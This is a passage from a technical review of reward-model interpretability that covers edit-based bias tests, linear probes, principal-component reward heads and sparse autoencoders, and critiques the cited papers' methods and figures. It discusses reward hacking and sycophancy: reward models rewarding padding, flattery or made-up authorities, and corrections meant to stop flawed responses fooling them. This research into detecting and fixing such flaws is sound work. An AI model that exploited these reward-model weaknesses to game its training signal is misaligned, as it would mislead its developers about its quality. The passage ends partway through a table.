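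The table shows the percentage of behaviours that passed both parts of the test, with three behaviours for each of 300 new pairs. The explainer here is a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model.

| Source of the explanation | FsfairX (Llama 3) | Skywork-V2 (Qwen3 1.7B) | RM-Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preset attributes | 21.1 | 23.1 | 19.2 |
| GPT-4o | 35.6 | 35.0 | 38.1 |
| Explainer before feedback | 32.3 | 27.1 | 38.0 |
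| Explainer after feedback | 48.4 | 41.4 | 42.9 |

Feedback from the reward model clearly helped, but more than half of the final explanations still failed. The test also counts any change in the right direction, however small. If irrelevant edits were equally likely to raise or lower the score, a quarter of irrelevant explanations would pass, but He and colleagues don't report the actual rate.

Side effects of the rewriting could also produce passes. A rewriting model may polish a weak response while adding a behaviour and damage a good response while removing that behaviour. Both scores would then move in the predicted direction even if the behaviour had no effect. In one example, which asked why cattle can fly, adding "No—cattle cannot fly" to the start of a muddled answer raised its score by 2.7 but also made it clearer. Moving the direct answer to the end of a good response lowered its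 score by 1.3 and changed little else, so that edit is better evidence about the effect of the answer's position. These results lack the correction that Reber and colleagues developed, because He and colleagues made only one rewrite in each direction.

The explainer can also help to find faults. In 50 pairs scored by RM-Mistral-7B, He and colleagues kept behaviours that passed the test and came from pairs where the model disagreed with people. After merging similar ones, they had six:

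- padding
- polished, expert-sounding language
- repeating the user's context
- widening the scope beyond the question
- assertive wording
- precise-looking statements of uncertainty

Each of the three reward models was retrained on rejected responses to which the faulty behaviours found in that model had been added, so that it would learn not to reward them. Accuracy on a test of reward hacking rose from 70.2% to 77.8% for FsfairX, from 70.2% to 78.7% for RM-Mistral-7B and from 76.9% to 78.0% for Skywork. Training on the same amount of ordinary preference data produced 60% to 71% of these gains, so the discovered behaviours account for less than half of the improvement.

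### Five biases in five reward models

*One Bias After Another* tests for specific biases in five reward models: three second-generation models from Skywork, one from the Allen Institute for AI, and an older one built on DeBERTa, a smaller language model.

The test for length used grade-school mathematics problems. Each had a wrong solution, a correct solution of similar length (about 170 to 180 words on average) and a wordier version of the correct solution (477 words). A reward model that ignores verbosity should prefer the correct solution to the wrong one equally often, whichever version of the correct solution is used.

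| Reward model | Correct solution preferred, normal length | Correct solution preferred, wordy | Wordy, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa could not distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones at normal length but strongly favoured the wordy version. The four newer models did the opposite, perhaps because their developers had tried to remove the preference for long responses from the training data. The wordy solutions came from a single rewrite by an 8-billion-parameter model, so new mistakes or awkward phrasing may explain part of the drop.

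In RewardBench 2, however, all five models tended to score longer responses higher, with rank correlations of 0.27 to 0.61. For the four newer models, natural and edited responses therefore suggest opposite preferences, as in the invented example above. The two results don't conflict, because differences between prompts and subjects also affect the correlation.

The test for overconfidence puts "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before an answer. Adding this phrase to the correct answer lowered the reward models' accuracy in choosing it over a direct wrong answer by 22.6 percentage points on average. The models also usually preferred a direct wrong answer to a hedged one.

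To test for sycophancy, the researchers had the user suggest a wrong answer. They used only questions where the reward model ranked the right answer first without the suggestion. The models then agreed with the user 24% to 63% of the time.

To test the effect of answer order, they listed the options in a sentence and moved the correct one from first to last. DeBERTa favoured the last option, while the other models tended to favour the first.

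The evidence on model style comes from unedited responses. For 4,800 responses, the researchers measured how probable each one was under one language model compared with a panel of nine others, then correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value and reached 0.37. All five reward models, including the two built on Llama, gave higher scores to text that was typical of Qwen2.5-7B. Because the responses were not edited, text typical of that model may simply have been better.

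### How far the correction works

The correction in *One Bias After Another* needs access to the final hidden state h. The researchers average the hidden states of responses that have a property, subtract the average for responses that lack it, and scale the result to a vector p of length one. Before the reward head reads h, they remove the part that lies along p:

h' = h − (p · h) p

With a linear reward head, the score changes by −(p · h)(w · p), where w is the reward direction.

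The correction closed most of the length gap in four of the models but little of it in Skywork Llama 8B. It also nearly removed the average penalty for hedging, but it made the models less likely to prefer the direct version of a correct answer. On mathematics questions where Skywork Llama 8B had ranked the right answer first, it preferred the direct version every time before the correction and only 60% of the time afterward. The results for answer order varied by model.

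The correction failed for sycophancy because it removed useful agreement along with the harmful kind. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, the AllenAI model followed wrong suggestions 36% of the time after the correction, down from 50%. But on questions it had originally got wrong, it followed correct suggestions 37% of the time, down from 83%. The researchers also argue that no single direction could remove the preference for model style.

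Together, the length, answer-order and hedging corrections lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. When the reward models picked the best of 64 solutions to mathematics problems, the length correction raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%, but the whole gain came from DeBERTa. The other four models changed by 0.2 points or less. So the correction can remove a measured bias without making a strong reward model better at choosing answers.

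### Scoring every one-word answer

Editing tests only the changes that someone thinks of making. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, avoided this by having ten reward models score every possible one-token response to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Each model scored every token in its vocabulary, about 128,000 for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma. However, these responses differ in more than one attribute.

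Two reward models from the same developer, one built on Gemma and one on Llama, had similar aims but ranked tokens quite differently. The Gemma model ranked "love", "wonder" and "hope" near the top and slurs and words for violence at the bottom. The Llama model ranked "freedom" and "opportunity" highly, and most of its lowest-ranked tokens were fragments of computer code. Christian and colleagues suggest that training for harmlessness affected the Gemma model more and training for helpfulness affected the Llama model more, but the two also differ in size and starting model.

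Another test compared reward models' rankings of about 7,500 items, including people, things and concepts, with a human ranking based on website visitors' choices between pairs. The average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.55 between reward models and 0.29 between reward models and people. The top-ranked item was "Unconditional love" for five models, the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* for ArmoRM, and "Sports bra" for another model. "Black people" ranked about 203rd in the human ranking and 6,591st on average in the models' rankings. Christian and colleagues think such terms may appear disproportionately in rejected training responses, although they did not examine the training data.

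Models with similar positions on the RewardBench leaderboard tended to rank tokens similarly. Knowing whether two models started from the same language model improved predictions of this similarity only a little, so the study is weak evidence that reward models inherit preferences from their starting models. More common words also tended to score higher, and for some models this held even after the researchers controlled for how positive the words were.

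One-word answers are unlike the responses reward models normally score, and formatting can change their scores a lot. In a search over three-token answers, "LIFE" with stray asterisks in front scored 9.4 in the Gemma model, while "LOVE" alone scored 4.6. The study is better evidence that these models aren't interchangeable than it is evidence of what any of them rewards in a full response.

### Do the effects vary by task?

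None of these works makes the same edit to different kinds of text, such as summaries and programs, and compares the changes in score. Reber and colleagues use several kinds of text but compare estimation methods and reward models. Christian and colleagues ask only questions about value, and found that negative words scored higher when they asked for the worst thing instead of the best. Some answers, such as "depends", did well on both questions, so the ranking did not simply reverse. This shows that a score depends on the question, which is a much weaker finding than specialisation by task.

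He et al. came closer but discarded the task-specific patterns. To describe RM-Mistral-7B's general preferences, they merged the explanations for 100 pairs into 15 patterns and had a language model remove those specific to one task or domain. One pattern about summaries remained, a preference for keeping concrete details, emotional context and the flow of the story. The list also includes preferences for avoiding digressions and for going beyond the question. Both could be real if they apply to different prompts, but we can't tell from the list when each applies.

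*One Bias After Another* reports results separately for four sets of questions: grade-school mathematics, MMLU, PlausibleQA (factual questions with plausible wrong answers) and BigBench (a mixture of reasoning tasks). The table shows its published figures before correction, averaged over the five reward models.

| Measure | Mathematics | MMLU | PlausibleQA | BigBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers a hedged wrong answer to a direct wrong answer | 7.6% | 15.5% | 26.4% | 16.9% |
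| Follows the user's wrong suggestion | 59.7% | 37.1% | 29.9% | 49.1% |
| Accuracy gap between first and last position in a sentence | 18.3 points | 5.9 points | 6.3 points | 12.4 points |

All five models were least tolerant of hedging in mathematics, and four were most likely to follow a wrong suggestion there. The AllenAI model varied most on hedging, preferring the hedged wrong answer 6% of the time in mathematics and 63% on PlausibleQA.

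The sycophancy result could arise even if agreement has no more weight in mathematics. A reward model may be poor at distinguishing the correct answer among four bare numbers, so that answer may lead by only a small margin, and a small bonus for agreement would be enough to change the ranking. The hedging result is less open to this objection because both answers are wrong, but it shows only how often hedging lowers the score, not by how much. All four datasets contain questions with short answers, so the results compare subjects and question formats and don't cover summarising or writing code.

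### What a change in score cannot show about the inside of the model

If making a response wordier lowers its score, the cause may be one component that tracks length or many that respond to repetition and filler. Editing the response gives the same result in both cases, so telling them apart requires changes inside the network, such as activation patching, which a later section covers.

An edit that leaves the score unchanged is just as ambiguous. The model may still represent the attribute, or two components may respond to it in opposite ways and cancel out. An average effect of zero across tasks can also hide a positive effect on one task and a negative effect on another, which is a particular problem when studying specialisation.

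*One Bias After Another* shows that a reward model can encode wordiness more clearly than another model does, yet have its accuracy affected less by it. The researchers trained a linear classifier on each model's final hidden states to separate wordy solutions from concise ones, then measured the probability that it would rank a random wordy solution above a random concise one. Guessing gives 0.5. The classifier scored 0.999 for Skywork Llama 8B, the reward model whose accuracy changed least when solutions became wordier, and 0.837 for DeBERTa, whose accuracy changed most.

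## Directions in the final hidden state: probes and principal components

The classifier that separated wordy from concise solutions in *One Bias After Another* is a probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's hidden states while leaving the model unchanged. If the probe can predict a label such as "verbose" from the hidden state, the hidden state contains that information. Because probes are trained on labels, researchers can only use them to look for objectives that someone has already named. Principal component analysis finds directions without labels, but researchers then have to work out what those directions mean. Both methods usually start from the final hidden state h.

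### Six probes for six objectives

*Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces MRMBench, a benchmark that tests reward models with probes instead of preference pairs. It covers six dimensions: harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The harmlessness labels come from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of responses graded for harm. The labels for the other five dimensions come from HelpSteer, whose ratings were also used to train five of ArmoRM's heads. The easy version of the benchmark merges the ratings into two labels, such as harmful and harmless, and the hard version uses three.

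Each probe is a single linear layer that turns h into a probability for each label. Huo and colleagues froze the reward model, trained each probe for one pass over 9,800 to 14,700 labelled responses, and measured its accuracy on about 1,000 others. They also tried hidden states from earlier layers of two reward models, and the last layer gave the best results. One pass in batches of 128 is only 77 to 115 updates, so a probe could have low accuracy because it needed more training, even if h contained the information.

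On the easy version, the reward model GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B averaged 79.6%, compared with 75.2% for a baseline built on the same language model. Huo and colleagues conclude that reward models capture human preferences well, though none does best on every dimension. But the labels are uneven, with 87% of training responses labeled "basic" for complexity and 75% labeled "succinct" for verbosity. Several reward models also have exactly the same accuracy on a given probe, as they would if their probes always guessed the more common label. The second column of the table shows these repeated figures.

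| Probe (easy version) | Repeated figure, probably from guessing | GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B | URM-LLaMA-3-8B | Baseline, LLaMA-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.5 | 90.9 | 85.0 | 80.4 |
| Helpfulness | 71.7 | 71.1 | 75.3 | 66.3 |
| Correctness | 74.5 | 72.6 | 77.2 | 69.4 |
| Coherence | 72.6 | 69.9 | 72.4 | 67.0 |
| Complexity | 90.9 | 91.1 | 90.9 | 89.1 |
| Verbosity | 82.2 | 82.2 | 82.2 | 79.1 |

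If guessing yields those figures, a probe that ignored the response would average 74.4%, which is higher than four of the five baselines in the main results. GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B clearly beats guessing only on harmlessness. URM-LLaMA-3-8B, one of the two best models overall, adds about three points on helpfulness and correctness. The benchmark therefore provides good evidence that many reward models encode harmlessness, but weak evidence about the other five objectives. A measure that ignores how common each label is, such as the one *One Bias After Another* used for wordiness, would be more informative.

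The baselines don't show what preference training contributed either, because they are also reward models trained on open-source preference data, according to the conference version of the paper (Wang, Huo and colleagues, 2026). The natural control would be the language model before preference training, since it may already encode whether a response is harmful.

### Do probe results predict the language model trained afterwards?

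Huo and colleagues trained ten reward models from two starting language models and five amounts of preference data, ranging from 50,000 to 400,000 pairs. They then used each reward model to train the same language model with reinforcement learning. A judge compared the trained models' responses with the original model's, giving a separate win rate for each objective. The correlation between probe accuracy and win rate was above 0.8 for all six objectives. The win rate for overall quality had a correlation of 0.89 with the average MRMBench score, 0.78 with RM-Bench (a test that ranks pairs of responses) and 0.34 with RewardBench.

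These figures are imprecise because there are only ten reward models, and the design makes high correlations likely. A reward model with more training data or a larger backbone should encode most qualities better and also train a better language model. Correctness probes could then predict the language model's correctness only because both improve as the reward model improves overall. If the verbosity probe predicted verbosity better than the harmlessness probe did, that would be evidence for a specific link, but the paper doesn't report this comparison.

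Probe accuracy also doesn't show whether a reward model rewards or penalises a feature. For verbosity, the judge picked the more concise response, so reward models with more accurate verbosity probes tended to produce more concise language models. But a reward model that rewarded padding could encode length just as clearly as one that penalised it.

### Why the score can ignore what a probe finds

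A probe can predict wordiness perfectly from h even when wordiness doesn't affect the score. If making a response wordier moves h by δ, the score changes by w · δ, where w is the reward direction, so the score stays the same when δ is orthogonal to w. The probe is trained without using w.

The angle between the probe's direction and w doesn't determine how closely their scores agree, because hidden states vary much more along some directions than others. For example, in a hidden state with three entries, the differences between responses might be independent across entries, with a standard deviation of 10 in the first entry and 1 in the others. The directions (0.2, 0.98, 0) and (0.2, 0, 0.98) are almost at right angles, with a cosine of 0.04, but their scores would have a correlation of 0.81 because both directions give a small weight to the first entry, which varies most.

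In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) kept the hidden states of an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model and fitted a new reward direction to people's choices in two datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment.

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine between new and original directions | 0.012 | 0.055 |
| Correlation between their scores | 0.63 | 0.75 |
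| Accuracy, original direction | 59.0% | 63.6% |
| Accuracy, new direction | 63.3% | 70.5% |

The average of w · δ over pairs of responses that differ in an attribute and little else is a better measure of how much that attribute matters than the cosines, which alone would make the two directions seem unrelated. With a linear head, this average is exactly the change in score that response editing measures, so computing it from the hidden states still requires good edits.

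A direction's name can also be unreliable, because the direction can depend on which model wrote the examples as well as on the concept. Eldagla and colleagues gave two language models identical prompts to write contrasting responses for six concepts, then computed each concept's direction from the difference between the average hidden states. The cosine between the two models' directions for the same concept averaged 0.667, but it ranged from 0.953 for creativity to −0.248 for repetition, where the directions were partly opposed. Directions computed from two halves of one model's examples agreed closely (0.85 to 0.99), which rules out a shortage of examples as the cause.

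### Removing a direction from the reward head

Nadaf classes measures of alignment between a concept and w as observational, because they change nothing in the model. An intervention is simple at this point in the network. For a direction v of length one, an investigator can replace w with

w' = w − α (w · v) v

When α is 1, moving h along v no longer affects the score. *One Bias After Another* subtracted the direction from h instead, which has the same effect when the head is linear.

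Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) used this edit in *HARVE* to make reward models harder to fool. They collected pairs of a good response and a flawed one, many of them on legal questions, where the flaw might be a made-up authority or a missing caveat. For each kind of flaw, they took the pairs that the reward model ranked wrongly and averaged the hidden-state differences, flawed minus good, to get v. The flawed response scored higher in all of these pairs, so w · v must be positive. This guarantees that v affects the score, whereas a probe's direction might not.

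Removing three or four such directions raised accuracy on the targeted kinds of flaw by an average of 21.1 percentage points across eight reward models. However, the chosen values of α ranged from 1.10 to 2.50, and any value above 1 makes the head penalise v. The gain therefore comes from an added penalty as well as a removed reward.

The same edit also had different effects in different domains. For GRM-Llama-3.2, a 3-billion-parameter reward model, accuracy on the hard part of RM-Bench rose from 31.8% to 64.3% in chat and from 26.2% to 47.1% in code, but fell from 36.2% to 28.9% in mathematics. On balance, the directions had therefore lowered accuracy in chat and code and raised it in mathematics. This is fairly direct evidence that one fixed preference can help in one domain and hurt in another, although the pattern varied between reward models.

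### Measuring distance to labelled examples

Huo and colleagues also propose a way to find which objectives a particular score relies on, which they call inference-time probing. They group the validation examples for each objective by label, average the hidden states in each group to get a centroid c, and compute the distance from a new response's hidden state to every centroid:

d = ‖h − c‖

They interpret a short distance to the harmlessness centroids as a sign that the score depends heavily on harmlessness. For example, a prompt asking how to make a pipe bomb gave short distances to those centroids.

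Distance doesn't measure dependence, though, because it counts movement in every direction equally, including directions orthogonal to w, which can't affect the score. Distance also reflects the subject of the prompt. The harmlessness examples come from a dataset about harmful requests and the others from a general one, so a question about bombs would probably land near the harmlessness centroids however the reward head scored it.

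The evidence for the method comes from using it as a filter during reinforcement learning. Huo and colleagues discarded any response whose hidden state was too far from all the centroids. The resulting language model won 62.5% of comparisons with its starting point, against 57.3% without the filter and 54.3% when they discarded the same number of responses at random. So the distances contain useful information. But when they varied the number of centroids per objective, one centroid gave a win rate of 63.0% and two gave 63.5%. A single centroid is the average of all the examples, so it contains no information about which were harmful or verbose. The filter therefore seems to work by detecting unusual responses, on which the reward model is less reliable, and its success is weak evidence that the method can identify which objective produced a score.

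### Components without names

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, look for objectives that nobody has labelled. They call the result Decomposed Reward Models. For each of about 550,000 preference pairs, they subtract the rejected response's hidden state from the chosen one's:

z = h(x, y_chosen) − h(x, y_rejected)

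Principal component analysis then finds the direction along which these differences vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for the most remaining variation, and so on. Each component w_i becomes a reward head with the score w_i · h. The analysis can't determine which end of a component people prefer, so Luo and colleagues also use its negative, −w_i. The main experiments use 50 components and their negatives, for a total of 100 heads.

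To adapt the heads to a task or a person, they take a few labelled pairs (5 or 15), compute each head's average Bradley–Terry loss L_i on them, and set its weight to

k_i = exp(−L_i) / Σ exp(−L_j)

The exponential undoes the logarithm in the loss, so each head's weight, before division by the total, is the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the choices people made. Suppose a component gives every chosen response a probability of 0.8. Its negative gives 0.2, and together they contribute (0.8 − 0.2) w_i = 0.6 w_i to the combined direction. If another component gives 0.8 to half the choices and 0.2 to the other half, it and its negative both get a weight of 0.4 and cancel out.

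The combined head is a single direction, as it is for any one prompt in ArmoRM. But ArmoRM's gating network computes its weights from the prompt, while this method needs new labelled pairs for each task.

### The derivation from the preference loss

Principal component analysis looks for variation and preference learning looks for what separates winners from losers, so it isn't obvious why the first should help with the second. Luo and colleagues offer a derivation. They assume that the differences z average zero and choose w to maximise

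E[log σ(w · z)] − λ‖w‖²

where λ is a positive penalty on large weights. The gradient is E[(1 − σ(w · z)) z] − 2λw. When w · z is small, 1 − σ(w · z) is approximately 1/2 + c(w · z) for some constant c. The 1/2 drops out because z averages zero, and setting the rest to zero gives

Σw = (2λ/c) w

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of z. This is the equation for an eigenvector of Σ, and those eigenvectors are the principal components.

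The argument fails when c is calculated. The logistic function has a slope of 1/4 at zero, so c is −1/4 and the equation becomes Σw = −8λw. The eigenvalues of a covariance matrix are variances along particular directions, so they can't be negative. The only solution is w = 0, a head that gives every response the same score.

If z averages zero, the best head is exactly w = 0, even without the approximation or the penalty. In that case w · z also averages zero for every w, and because log σ is concave, spreading its inputs around zero always lowers its average. Any head that gives different scores therefore loses more on its confident mistakes than it gains on its confident successes.

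Luo and colleagues also consider heads with a fixed length of one, which rules out w = 0. To second order,

log σ(u) ≈ −log 2 + u/2 − u²/8

The middle term averages zero, and the last term averages minus one eighth of the variance along w. The loss is therefore lowest in the direction of least variance, which is the last principal component.

The assumption that z averages zero causes the trouble. In real preference data, chosen responses differ from rejected ones on average, and a reward head first learns from that average difference. Suppose the chosen response is always one unit more correct, and is ten units longer in half the pairs and ten units shorter in the other half. A head that scores correctness would get every pair right. But subtracting the average difference removes correctness, because the difference in correctness is the same in every pair. The first principal component is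 then length, which gets half the pairs right whichever sign it has. Luo and colleagues used scikit-learn's default settings, which subtract the average.

The paper says that the connection is approximate and that the two methods aren't equivalent. The derivation gives no reason to prefer the leading components, so the case for them depends on the experiments.

One reason the components might work anyway is that two of the three backbones came from finished reward models. Preference training may already have spread the hidden states along the direction that separates good responses from bad ones, in which case the first component would roughly recover the existing reward direction. Consistent with this, the first component alone scored 0.735 on RewardBench with the Gemma-2B reward model, compared with 0.733 for a head trained on the same preference data.

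### How much comes from the components

Luo and colleagues tested the method on RewardBench and on the Reasonable Preference Reversal test (RPR), which concerns personal preferences. From RPR they used five attributes: user-friendliness, storytelling, linguistic creativity, scientific rigour and humour. As a control, they replaced the components with 100 random directions, weighted in the same way. The table shows average accuracy with 5 labelled pairs per attribute for RPR and 15 per section for RewardBench.

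| Backbone | Test | One trained head | Random heads (uniform) | Random heads (Gaussian) | Principal components |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B reward model | RPR | 0.714 | 0.848 | 0.771 | 0.900 |
| Gemma-2B reward model | RewardBench | 0.733 | 0.787 | 0.786 | 0.814 |
| Llama3-8B reward model | RPR | 0.844 | 0.823 | 0.875 | 0.931 |
| Llama3-8B reward model | RewardBench | 0.871 | 0.857 | 0.868 | 0.885 |
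| Gemma-2-9B language model | RPR | 0.746 | 0.630 | not reported | 0.796 |
| Gemma-2-9B language model | RewardBench | 0.759 | 0.770 | not reported | 0.830 |

For the Gemma-2B reward model on RPR, accuracy rises from 0.714 with one trained head to 0.900 with principal components, but random uniform heads already reach 0.848, which is 72% of the gain. The single trained head is at a disadvantage because it gets none of the five labelled pairs and has to use the same direction for humour as for scientific rigour. Much of the improvement comes from reweighting many different heads for each attribute. An ensemble of trained heads, reweighted in the same way, reached only 0.721, probably because the heads were too similar.

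The components still beat both kinds of random head in every row, and for the other two backbones random heads sometimes did worse than the trained head. So the leading components are a better starting set than random directions, but it is hard to say by how much. In 2,048 dimensions, uniform and Gaussian random directions should behave almost identically if both are centred on zero, yet their RPR scores for Gemma-2B differ by 0.077. Either the uniform weights weren't centred on zero or the result depends heavily on which random heads Luo and colleagues drew. The standard deviations they report measure variation across choices of labelled pairs, not across repeated draws of the heads.

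The last two rows show that the method also works on a backbone with no reward-model training. The paper's text reports that the method beats the trained head by 7.8% on RewardBench and 26% on RPR, but those figures match the comparison with random heads. The relative gains over the trained head are about 9% on RewardBench and 7% on RPR.

A useful additional control would be to fit a single direction to the same five pairs without the components, starting from the trained head. If that direction performed as well as the components, they would be unnecessary for adaptation, though they might still help with interpretation.

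### What the components stand for

Luo and colleagues measured the accuracy of each head and reported the best one for each attribute. With the Gemma-2B reward model, head 9 scored 0.964 on humour, compared with 0.690 for the trained head. Head 12 scored 0.825 on storytelling, compared with the trained head's 0.662.

They picked these heads using the same data they scored them on, which inflates the scores. With about 80 pairs per attribute, the best of 100 heads with no real ability should score about 0.64. Chance selection can't explain 0.964, but it could explain smaller differences, such as 0.885 against 0.817 for linguistic creativity. Choosing each head on half the pairs and testing it on the other half would remove the inflation.

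Head 9 scored high on humour but also tied for best on user-friendliness, so its humour score doesn't show that it is a humour component. It might track an informal tone, which would help with both. Similarly, head 12 was best on both storytelling and creativity. Luo and colleagues say that they did not inspect the heads individually, so these labels come only from accuracy on test sets.

Principal components must also be at right angles, even though the directions for human objectives may not be. If conciseness and clarity correspond to directions 60 degrees apart, no set of components can match both. A component can also account for a lot of variation simply because responses differ a lot in length or format. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026), which uses the same technique to study how training changes language models, checks for this by comparing its components with directions fitted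 to labels, including one found by logistic regression.

### Attributes and real users

RPR tests each attribute separately, so all five labelled pairs for humour reflect the same preference. Real people may be less consistent, or may differ less from one another. Eldagla and colleagues tested this on PRISM and Community Alignment, which record who made each choice. They learned a small set of reward directions shared by all users, gave each user their own weights on those directions, and split the weights into an average part and a personal part.

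The personal part did not improve accuracy. On Community Alignment, including it changed accuracy by −0.07 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.19. For new users, weights fitted to five pairs were 1.2 points less accurate than the average weights. The method can find individual preferences when they are strong enough. After the researchers added opposite artificial preferences for two groups of PRISM users, accuracy in predicting them rose from 54% to 83%. The method may have missed weaker preferences, particularly in PRISM, where the median user had only 15 test pairs.

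Eldagla and colleagues learned their directions from preferences instead of using principal components, and they used a different reward model, so their result isn't a direct test of Luo and colleagues' method. But it suggests that a large gain on separate, named attributes may not carry over to the mixed preferences of real users.

### Do different tasks use different components?

Each section of RewardBench has its own set of weights k_i across the 100 heads. With the Gemma-2B reward model, the weights for Chat were mostly on the first few heads, those for Chat Hard and Safety were spread more evenly, and those for Reasoning, which covers code and mathematics, were more on heads 1 to 50. The range "1 to 50" is ambiguous because the 100 heads are 50 components and their negatives. Depending on the numbering, it could mean the components with the most variation or one sign of every component.

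Luo and colleagues also calculated the correlations between profiles. Storytelling correlated at about 0.87 with both humour and linguistic creativity. Scientific rigour correlated at −0.46 with Chat and −0.35 with storytelling. Heads that ranked the Chat pairs well therefore tended to rank the scientific-rigour pairs badly, and Luo and colleagues suggest that rigour may conflict with other preferences.

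The trained head, a single direction, scored 0.944 on Chat and 0.881 on scientific rigour, which is evidence against a serious conflict between the two tasks. Its rigour score was as high as that of any of the 100 separate heads. Two tasks can favour different components and still be compatible, because one direction can combine components that help with each. The negative correlation may also reflect how the pairs in the two benchmarks were chosen. Many Chat pairs compare a response from a strong language model with one from a weak model, so almost any sign of polish would identify the preferred response.

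These profiles also describe new heads that Luo and colleagues fitted to labelled examples from each task. They show which directions in the hidden state would predict the right answers in Chat or Reasoning, whereas the original reward model applies the same w to both. To find out what that model rewards in each task, one could write w as a sum of the components, w = Σ a_i w_i. Component i then adds a_i (w_i · z) to the score gap in a given pair. The coefficients a_i are the same for every task, but the average of w_i · z varies, so these amounts would show whether the model ranks programs and chat responses by different components. Luo and colleagues do not report these amounts.

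## Sparse features that raise or lower the score

Principal component analysis can find no more components than the hidden state has entries. A reward model whose hidden state has 4,096 entries may respond to far more than 4,096 different things, most of them absent from any one response. A sparse autoencoder can represent these because its dictionary can hold many thousands of features, and it rewrites each hidden state as a sum of the few that are active. Like principal component analysis, it needs no labels, so someone still has to work out what each feature means.

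### How the autoencoder works

The encoder turns the hidden state h into one number per feature, called the feature's activation:

f = TopK(E(h − m))

Here m is a learned constant vector and E is a matrix with one row per feature. The sparsity rule, TopK, keeps the K largest numbers and sets the rest to zero. If K is 2 and the encoder computes 3.1, 0.2, 2.4 and 0.9, the activations are 3.1, 0, 2.4 and 0. Another common design sets negative numbers to zero and penalises the total activation during training, so the number of active features varies.

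The decoder then tries to rebuild h. Its dictionary contains a vector d_i for each feature, and it adds these up in proportion to the activations:

ĥ = m + Σ f_i d_i

Training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary to minimize the squared length of the reconstruction error, e = h − ĥ. Because only a few features can be active at once, the error is smallest when each feature covers something that recurs in many texts, such as a refusal or a worked calculation. Researchers therefore hope that individual features will be easy to describe, but training does not guarantee this.

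### Splitting the score into features and a remainder

If the autoencoder reads the final hidden state, the score splits exactly. Substituting h = m + Σ f_i d_i + e into r = w · h + b gives

r = (w · m + b) + Σ f_i (w · d_i) + w · e

The first bracket is the same for every response. Each feature then adds its activation multiplied by w · d_i, its alignment with the reward direction, and the remainder w · e is the part of the score that the features miss. Between two responses to one prompt, the constant cancels:

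r_A − r_B = Σ (f_i,A − f_i,B)(w · d_i) + w · (e_A − e_B)

Suppose A is a terse, correct program and B is a commented program with a bug, and an autoencoder finds three features in them.

| Invented feature | Alignment | Activation in A | Activation in B | Adds to A | Adds to B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handles unusual inputs | 0.5 | 4 | 1 | 2.0 | 0.5 | +1.5 |
| Explanatory comments | 0.3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0.9 | −0.9 |
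| Off-topic remarks | −0.4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.4 | +0.4 |
| All features | | | | 2.0 | 1.0 | +1.0 |
| Remainder | | | | −0.3 | 0.9 | −1.2 |
| Total | | | | 1.7 | 1.9 | −0.2 |

The three features alone put A ahead by 1.0, a predicted preference of 73% for A. But the reward model scores B higher, because the remainder outweighs them. Someone who read only the three features would wrongly conclude that the model prefers A, and would have a plausible explanation for it.

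This can happen even when the reconstruction is good, because the autoencoder is trained without using w. Suppose h has a length of 50, w has a length of 1 and the error has a length of 5. The squared length of the error is then only 1% of that of h, yet the error could change the score by as much as 5. If the error pointed in a random direction in a 4,096-dimensional space, it would typically change the score by only about 0.08. Errors aren't random, so researchers have to measure the remainder for each reward model.

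*Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, a post from July 2024, looked for the features that most raised and lowered the score of a 7-billion-parameter reward model. In comments under the post, its author suggests training the autoencoder to preserve differences in reward as well as the hidden state, which would shrink the remainder directly. The author also notes there that many of the features affecting the reward for web addresses had similar directions, so the autoencoder had probably split one concept into several features. An objective split this way could look unimportant when features are ranked individually. The author also considered the reward model poor at separating chosen from rejected responses, so its features are weak evidence about better models.

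Eldagla and colleagues compare reward directions by finding the 50 features, out of 16,384, that align best with each one. This is quick because it needs no new responses, but alignment alone can also mislead, since a well-aligned feature that is almost never active adds almost nothing to any score.

### An early attempt on language models

Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, applied sparse autoencoders to language models that had been trained with feedback, not to reward models. In one experiment, the reward added up the values of the positive and negative words in a film review, so the researchers knew each word's exact value. They trained autoencoders on the five layers that had changed most and used the features to predict these values.

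The rank correlations (Kendall's τ) between predicted and true values were only 0.02 to 0.09 in three small models, although the predictions usually had the right sign. GPT-4 picked out features that seemed relevant to positive sentiment. Switching them off lowered the average reward from 1.95 to 1.69 in one model and from 2.07 to 1.96 in another, and left it at 1.43 in the third. These features accounted for only a small part of what the models had learned in training.

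The features an autoencoder learns depend on how it is trained, so Marks and colleagues trained two autoencoders with different dictionary sizes on each layer and interpreted only the features that appeared in both. They still warned that autoencoders can learn features that are absent from the data, or that combine several real ones.

### Three ways to use the features

In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) built an autoencoder into a new reward model, SARM. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) used an autoencoder to find safety features in reward models they had already trained. In *SparseRM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) used an autoencoder to choose directions for a small new reward head.

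| | SARM | SAFER | SparseRM |
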